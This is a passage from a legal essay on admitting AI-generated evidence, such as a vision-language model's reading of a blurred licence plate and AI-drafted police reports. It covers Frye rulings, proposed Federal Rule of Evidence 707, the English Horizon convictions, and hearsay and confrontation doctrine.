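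The judge applied *Frye* and excluded the enhanced video because he found no evidence that forensic video analysts accepted the method. He also feared that the video would confuse jurors and lead to a time-consuming trial within a trial about the software. The ruling did not affect the original video. His reasoning would also apply to an enhanced frame in which software had turned the smudge on the plate into an M.

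*Puloka* also shows that strict rules bind defendants. A defence lawyer who wants to use AI to find an alibi in hours of footage must meet the same standard as the prosecutor, usually with less money for experts.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, a damages expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot. He couldn't remember his prompt, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge put the same investment question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. When he asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it replied that experts should always verify them.

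The judge found the expert's calculations untrustworthy. He also held that lawyers in his court must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the other side can ask for a *Frye* hearing. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) noted that neither he nor the judge in *Puloka* found any evidence that the relevant field accepted the AI in question.

Copilot's answers differed by less than half a percent, which might be tolerable in an estimate of damages. Even a small error is unacceptable in reading a license plate, because a plate with one wrong character belongs to someone else.

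Federal judges have ruled differently depending on how much the expert relied on the software. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer finished his report on an allegedly defective wood-splitting maul and then asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The judge admitted his testimony because it rested on decades of experience and his own analysis. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), another judge excluded an expert's damages testimony, partly because he couldn't explain how one of his tools had scored the importance of patents. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a case about a Minnesota law against deepfakes, a judge excluded a declaration that contained citations invented by AI.

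The experts in *Weber* and *Ferlito* both said they had used a chatbot only as a cross-check, so that description alone doesn't settle admissibility. The engineer had an independent basis for his opinion that a judge could assess. A video analyst who had already read K?R 4??1 from the frame would have one too, but only for those four characters. The other three come only from the VLM, so they can't confirm the analyst's reading.

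None of these cases involved a VLM's description of police footage. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence offered without an expert is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. They may be right even though few reported rulings deal with the problem, because trial judges often rule aloud without publishing an opinion.

### Proposed Rule 707

Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". A prosecutor could then find it easier to introduce the VLM's answer alone than the testimony of an analyst who can be cross-examined. The committee, which Furman chairs, drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap.

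The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

The published rule covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

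Of 59 comments, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed a longer version, which differs from the first in several ways:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated", and drops the exemption for simple instruments.
- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
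- It requires reasonable notice to the other side.

Under a draft explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and which records it keeps or deletes. Draft One does not keep its first drafts, which would count against it on the last point. The note also recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

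The committee decided not to publish the new version for comment. It told its parent body, which met on 3 and 4 June, that it wanted to study the matter further and hear from technical experts in the autumn.

### Arguments for and against the rule

Supporters of the rule argue that if an expert who relies on a VLM has to show that it is reliable, a prosecutor shouldn't be able to avoid that requirement by offering the VLM's output without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in February 2026 for essentially this reason.

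Many critics objected that the draft was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term "machine-generated" literally covers a computer printout. Capra replied that the rule covers only output that would be expert opinion if it came from a person, which excludes emails and routine data. Changing the term to "artificial intelligence" helps, although committee members have also struggled to define AI.

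Capra's limit may leave some VLM descriptions outside Rule 707. Reading a plate takes no expertise, so a prosecutor could argue that the rule doesn't cover a VLM's plate reading. The defence has a good answer for KMR 4271, because no ordinary person can read the M, and anyone who claimed to would need special skill. But if a VLM writes that "the man in the grey hoodie passes a bag to the driver", the rule might not apply even if the bag never existed, because anyone who watched the video could say that without being an expert. Rule 1002 would still require the video if the prosecutor wanted to prove what it shows.

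Others consider the rule unnecessary. One lawyer told the committee that anyone offering such evidence would use an expert, so Rule 702 would already apply. *Gafford* weakens this objection, because an appeals court accepted a device's output from a witness who couldn't explain it. The device was an AirTag rather than a VLM, but a prosecutor could cite the case to support admitting a VLM's output.

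Some opponents feared instead that the rule would make AI evidence easier to admit by allowing parties to offer it without an expert. Capra calls this a misconception, because parties can already do so and the rule would restrict it. The critics did have a point about the wording, since the first version mentioned the difficulty of proceeding without an expert only in its note. The revision moved the expert requirement into the rule itself.

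The objection that the rule is premature is harder to dismiss. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see which problems arise, and there are still few reported cases. But waiting is risky because rulemaking is so slow. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. If such problems become common in 2027, judges will have to handle them with the existing rules until at least late 2029.

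### The October conference and after

The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. It planned to spend the morning hearing from AI experts and trial lawyers. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a second draft, Rule 901(c), are needed.

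Rule 901(c) concerns deepfakes. A party who calls an item a deepfake would first need evidence to support the claim, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The rule wouldn't help with KMR 4271 if the prosecutor openly presents it as a VLM's answer, but it could help if police passed off an AI-enhanced frame as the original.

Deepfakes seem to have received most of the attention. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause trouble for American courts. It also cites a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

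The committee doesn't appear to have advanced either rule since. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, how quickly the technology changes and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, the owner of KMR 4271 has to rely on the older rules, which should be enough if the defence knows that a VLM supplied the characters and the judge insists on seeing the frame.

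### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

England and Wales tried a broad rule on computer evidence and later abandoned it. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. Meeting this requirement was often a formality. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the country's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working, much as the American court later accepted Karen's evidence about her AirTag.

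The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then returned to the common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

The Post Office scandal showed how much harm unreliable computer evidence can do at trial. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls, many of them false, at local post offices. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices were prosecuted on the basis of Horizon data, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a court sent her to prison in 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults, without success.

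Defendants needed evidence of faults to overcome the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. A civil case exposed the bugs in 2019. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024.

The presumption that computers work properly contributed to the wrongful Horizon convictions, but the Post Office also withheld evidence it had a duty to disclose. A stricter rule might only have produced more certificates from people who knew nothing about the bugs. Section 69, which required proof that the computer was working properly, was in force when the first Horizon prosecutions began.

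It is unclear how the presumption would apply to a VLM. The software that wrote "KMR 4271" may have been working as its makers intended, because such models fill in characters. Proof that it ran normally wouldn't show that the M was on the plate. An English judge could still exclude the answer under section 78 of the 1984 Act if admitting it would make the proceedings unfair, but the defence would first need to know where the plate number came from.

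Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It suggested excluding everyday digital evidence, such as text messages and breath-test readings, from any new rule, which would avoid the breadth that critics disliked in Rule 707. It is unclear what will replace the presumption, or when. A useful replacement would require prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults and test results without the defence first having to prove a fault.

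## Who answers for an AI description under hearsay and confrontation rules

American law has two main protections against accusations from someone who isn't in court: the hearsay rule and the Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment. Their drafters had human accusers in mind, so neither fits a vision-language model (VLM) well. Suppose the judge lets the prosecutor tell the jury that the getaway car's plate was KMR 4271. The defence lawyer wants to question whoever read the M, but the VLM supplied that letter and the officer only copied it.

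Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Rule 802 excludes it unless an exception applies. If a shopkeeper told an officer that a car's plate began with KM, the officer normally can't repeat this at trial to prove what the plate was. The shopkeeper may have lied, misspoken, misremembered or misread the plate, and the defence can't test this by questioning the officer.

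The Confrontation Clause gives a criminal defendant the right to confront "the witnesses against him". Until *Crawford v. Washington* in 2004, a judge could admit an absent witness's statement if it seemed reliable enough. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that the Clause requires "testing in the crucible of cross-examination", however trustworthy a judge finds the statement. Prosecutors can't use an absent person's "testimonial" statement to prove its truth unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them.

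Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to create evidence for a prosecution. An officer's signed report on the robbery is almost certainly testimonial. A radio call giving the plate while the armed robber is still fleeing probably isn't, because its main purpose is to deal with an emergency.

### Output that counts as nobody's statement

Under the federal rules, only a person can make a statement, so courts usually hold that a machine's output isn't hearsay. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) begins with a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States, who said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled tack on the American side. In 2015, a federal appeals court accepted that the tack was a clear assertion and would have been "classic hearsay" if a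 person had placed it, but held that the hearsay rule didn't apply because software had placed it.

By the same reasoning, "KMR 4271" is hearsay if an absent officer read it from the frame. If a VLM produced it, no human made the reading, so it is not hearsay and the defendant loses a protection.

Some defendants have argued that the programmer is the real speaker behind a machine's output. In a 2007 case about a machine that tested blood for drugs, the defense made a similar argument about the technicians who ran it. The court answered that the technicians couldn't independently confirm or deny what was in the blood. Roth agrees that a programmer who builds a machine to report events hasn't witnessed them. She compares the programmer to an expert's PhD supervisor, who shaped the expert's methods but doesn't have to testify about every opinion the expert gives.

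But she rejects the conclusion that machines need no testing. In her account, a machine can mislead a jury in three ways, all of which apply to the blurred plate:

- Its design can make it report falsehoods, as when Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests. A prompt that demands at least six characters has a similar effect, even if its author meant no harm.
- Its output can be inarticulate. A thermometer in front of an air conditioner may correctly measure the cold air there and still mislead someone about the room. "KMR 4271" likewise doesn't indicate which characters are guesses.
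- It can analyse its input wrongly, for example by treating a smudge as an M.

Roth wants the defence to have ways to expose errors in machine output. She doesn't propose excluding all output that carries such risks, since complex software like Google Earth is often accurate.

### When a model rewrites what people said

An audio recording only conveys what a person said, and the hearsay rule applies to the speaker's words as usual. Draft One, a report-drafting tool, also repeats what people said but adds new wording. The view that machine output is nobody's statement therefore fits it poorly, though it suits a thermometer, which doesn't repeat anyone's words.

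Courts have faced a similar problem with human interpreters. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), a federal appeals court considered who had supplied the interpreter, any motive to distort, the interpreter's skill and what people did afterwards. It treated the interpreter as a conduit, so the translated words counted as the original speaker's own. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), another appeals court held that the English words were the interpreter's statements and that the defendant had a right to question the interpreter.

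For the Australian draft that changed "no threats" into a claim of earlier threats, the better solution is to treat the recording as the evidence of the woman's words and the draft as an unreliable summary of it. Treating the model as a conduit would attribute to her the opposite of what she said, and treating the new words as the model's own would leave nobody to cross-examine about them.

Misattribution could be even more damaging when the supposed speaker is the defendant, because the hearsay rule doesn't protect defendants from their own statements. Resch reports that Axon's guide advises officers to "echo back" what suspects say so that the microphone picks it up. If an officer says, "So you took the car," the suspect stays silent, and the model writes that the suspect admitted taking it, the report would present the officer's words as the suspect's confession.

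In England, if a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets a criminal court admit it only with proof that the information was accurate. This could apply to a narrative based on facts an officer typed in. It would help less with the M, which no person supplied unless the officer typed the suspected plate into the prompt.

### Three cases about laboratory reports

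In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors relied on certificates stating that a laboratory had identified cocaine, without calling the analysts who had signed them. The Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to question the analysts, and that his ability to call them himself did not satisfy that right. It refused to make an exception for neutral scientific testing, because a lawyer could ask which tests the analysts ran and whether they had the skill to interpret the results.

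*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) concerned a blood-alcohol test. The analyst was on unpaid leave, so the state called a colleague who knew the equipment but hadn't taken part in the test. New Mexico's highest court accepted this because it saw the analyst as a "mere scrivener" who copied a number from a machine. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, noting that the analyst had also certified that the sample's seal was unbroken, that the sample numbers matched and that he had followed a precise protocol. It added that an officer can't testify to a house number or a radar reading that only a colleague saw.

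In *Smith v. Arizona*, analyst Elizabeth Rast tested suspected drugs and left the laboratory before the trial. A substitute, Greggory Longoni, described her tests from her notes and then gave an "independent opinion" that matched hers. Arizona's courts allowed this on the theory that her notes only explained his opinion. The Supreme Court rejected that theory because his opinion had no value unless her notes were true. It left open whether the notes were testimonial, because the Arizona courts hadn't decided that, but advised them that notes written mainly for quality control or as reminders wouldn't be testimonial.

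Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed only with the result. He accused the majority of reviving an artificial style of testimony in which experts answer hypothetical questions. That style has a clear benefit in the plate example. A vehicle-records clerk could say who owns KMR 4271 if that was the getaway car's plate, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that it was.

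These cases give the car's owner strong protection against testimony from a substitute officer. If the officer who signed the report has left the force, a colleague can't read "KMR 4271" from it to the jury or base an "independent" opinion on it.

Hearsay and confrontation rules offer much less protection against the VLM's raw answer. *Bullcoming* didn't decide whether the Confrontation Clause covers output that a machine produces alone, and lower courts have mostly held that it doesn't. In a 2012 California case, Justice Goodwin Liu warned in dissent against gradually recreating "through machines instead of magistrates" the secret evidence-taking that the Clause was meant to stop. English magistrates once took sworn statements in private, and the Crown used those statements at trial in place of the witnesses.

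Roth relies on the same history to argue that a machine can be a "witness" under the Clause, especially if its software is secret and its makers built it for prosecutions. Most scholars who have considered the question disagree, and courts seem unlikely to accept her view soon. But her concern about incentives is justified, because the current rules can reward the state for reducing the visible human role in producing evidence.

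### What a signature changes

An officer who signs a report containing the plate number "KMR 4271" makes that statement his own, even if a model wrote every word. To use the report as evidence of the plate number, the prosecutor must normally call him to testify. Calling him is a fairly easy way to satisfy the Constitution's confrontation requirement.

In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison guard with a severe head injury had identified his attacker from a hospital bed. By the trial, he remembered making the identification but not seeing the attacker. The Supreme Court found no violation of the Confrontation Clause, because the defence could question him about his poor memory. The Clause would probably also be satisfied if the officer in the robbery case answered "I don't know" to every question about the M.

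The defence can still object under Rule 602, which limits ordinary witnesses to matters they know personally, because the officer doesn't know first-hand that the plate had an M.

### How the report reaches the jury

Rule 803(8) exempts many public records from the hearsay rule, but not police observations that prosecutors offer in a criminal case. The defence can sometimes use a police report against the prosecution. Prosecutors generally can't give the jury a police report that describes the crime, but they have two other ways to use its contents.

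The first is to refresh the officer's memory. He reads the report, puts it aside and testifies from what he now remembers. Almost anything may serve as a reminder. Judge Learned Hand's examples in 1946 included a song, a scent and "even a past statement known to be false". Under Rule 612, the defence may inspect a document the officer uses on the stand, question him about it and show the jury the relevant parts. If he read it only before testifying, the judge decides whether the defence gets it. In both cases, the rule covers what the officer read, which may be the final report rather than the AI's first draft.

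This procedure assumes that witnesses can distinguish a revived memory from something they have just read. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) studied 432 people who read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and returned to the subject 24 hours later. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that errors in an AI-written report distorted people's memory of the incident. Two safeguards, one of them active review, gave only partial protection. Reading a summary differs from being at the scene, so the effect on officers could be smaller or larger.

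The second way is recorded recollection, under Rule 803(5). If a witness once knew something but can't remember it well enough at trial, the prosecutor may have a record of it read aloud. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their memory, and it must accurately reflect what they knew. An example is a bystander who wrote down a license plate number and has since forgotten it.

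An officer who studied the frame and wrote "K?R 4??1" might meet these requirements, though the frame itself is better evidence. An officer who signed "KMR 4271" can't meet them for the M, 2 and 7, because he never knew those characters.

The rule works less well when the officer was present but the draft was wrong. Suppose he heard the woman in the Australian example deny any threats, missed the false sentence when he signed the report, and remembers nothing a year later. He may honestly testify that he always checks his reports, and a judge could then find that he adopted the sentence while his memory was fresh. The woman's supposed words would still need their own hearsay exception. Even if the judge excludes them, a lawyer who trusts the report may ask her in front of the jury why she has changed her story.

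### Cross-examining the officer about the plate

Suppose the officer testifies that the plate was KMR 4271. The defence lawyer has the frame and knows that police used a VLM.

| Question | Honest answer | Use to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Which characters can you read in this frame? | K, R, 4 and 1 | Limits his own knowledge to K?R 4??1 |
| Where did the other three come from? | The software | Shows that no witness read them |
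| Did you write down your own reading before you saw the software's? | No | Leaves no independent human record |
| Why did it choose M and not H? | I don't know | Shows that he can't defend the choice |
| Did it give any other answers? | I don't remember | Gives the lawyer a reason to demand the log |

After the second answer, the lawyer can ask the judge to strike the three characters and tell the jury to ignore them. But this works only if the officer is honest and the lawyer knows about the VLM. If the officer has sincerely come to see an M in the smudge, more questions may only make him sound more certain.

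The lawyer also can't learn from the officer how often the VLM invents characters. If the lawyer asks whether it makes mistakes, the officer may say he has never noticed one, which helps the prosecution. Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that the rules offer too few ways to challenge information when cross-examination can't expose its flaws.

### Whether signing makes an officer fully answerable

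Ferguson's analysis of AI-drafted police reports starts with their effects before trial. According to Jotwell's review of his article, writing a report forces an officer to account for an arrest, and the tedium of paperwork discourages some unnecessary arrests. An AI draft can also blur the order of events, and that order may decide whether a search was lawful. Ferguson argues that replacing the officer as the main author weakens the report's authority and the officer's responsibility for it.

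Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, gives an example of how an AI-drafted report could excuse an illegal search. A microphone may pick up a remark that the officer never heard. If the draft includes it, the report seems to give him a reason for the search that he didn't have at the time. Stanley also points out that an officer's memory and a recording are normally two separate sources of evidence. A report that only restates the recording leaves one source, and may alter the officer's memory as well.

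One argument is that an officer who adopts a text under oath is fully answerable for it, whoever wrote it. Witnesses often sign statements that lawyers drafted, and courts don't excuse them for failing to read what they signed. The defence can confront the officer with every false sentence. Accepting "the AI wrote it" as an excuse would leave careless officers better off than they are now.

This reply is right about responsibility, since a department can discipline an officer who signs without checking, and jurors can distrust him. It's also mostly right about events he saw and still remembers. But perjury generally requires a knowing falsehood, so the threat of prosecution does little to prevent a mistake he didn't notice. Holding him responsible for the M also doesn't give him any knowledge of it, so the defence would still have nobody at trial who could explain the reading.

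Ferguson doesn't think disclosure laws alone will be enough, and calls for critical assessment by courts, legal experts and defence lawyers. According to Resch's summary, he suggests asking officers what they compared the draft with, how long the review took, which discrepancies they found and where they noted them. Good answers make the report more credible, so the questions are fair to careful officers too.

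### What the defence could ask for

Disclosing the tool's earlier outputs would be the easiest remedy, if police kept them. Roth proposes treating them like a human witness's earlier statements, which the federal Jencks Act requires prosecutors to hand over after the witness testifies. The defence wouldn't first have to show that the outputs were favourable or important, as it would under *Brady*. She compares withholding them to taking several photographs of an accident and showing the jury only the most helpful one. At least two federal appeals courts have refused to treat computer output as a "statement" under the Act, so her proposal would probably need a new rule.

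An English case suggests how useful a complete record can be. The trial stopped because a complainant had consulted an AI tool before cross-examination. Everything the tool had provided was on record, so the jury could see it. Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* quotes the Court of Appeal's lead judgment, which contrasts this with ordinary witness coaching, where nobody can later determine what the coach suggested.

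The defense would learn more if it could test the tool. Some makers of DNA software already let defendants try their programs for a limited time without seeing the code. If the software picks tokens at random, 100 runs on the same frame would produce KMR 4271 only three or four times on average, given the 3.5% probability in the earlier example. Jurors could understand that result without training. If the answers all agree, the expert would need to test the software on other illegible plates. Both tests require the same version, prompt and settings that police used.

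Reviews of source code have exposed serious faults in older machines. An expert who reviewed the code of a breath-alcohol device in New Jersey documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect a reading. The state's highest court ordered changes for future use. But no line of code in a VLM explains why it reads a smudge as an M, because that behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. The useful parts to examine are the vendor's instructions and the steps that crop, shrink or enhance the image. A judge could order the vendor to disclose those under a confidentiality order without releasing the whole program.

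A live expert could explain to jurors why a VLM fills gaps, but probably not why it chose this M. Roth warns that an expert who merely repeats a machine's conclusion can make it look scrutinized when no one has tested the machine. She suggests that programmers could instead appear before a scientific commission each time their software changes. That would spare them from testifying in every robbery trial and help defendants who can't afford an expert.

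Welton (2024) argues that the right combination depends on the machine, and that tailoring rights to each machine answers judges who call machine confrontation impractical. *Beyond Cross-Examination* supports letting opponents directly examine a standardized process, but disputes the claim that this makes courtroom questioning a waste of time. The blurred plate case requires both testing the VLM and questioning the officer, because testing can show how often the VLM invents characters, but only the officer can explain why he chose this frame, asked this question and copied this answer.

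For most defendants, the earlier outputs and the prompt should come first, because a lawyer can read them in minutes and use them before a plea. If they show that the VLM also returned KHR 4861 and KNR 4201 for the same frame, the defence may not need the source code or an expert. If the record is missing or contains only one answer, access for testing becomes much more important.
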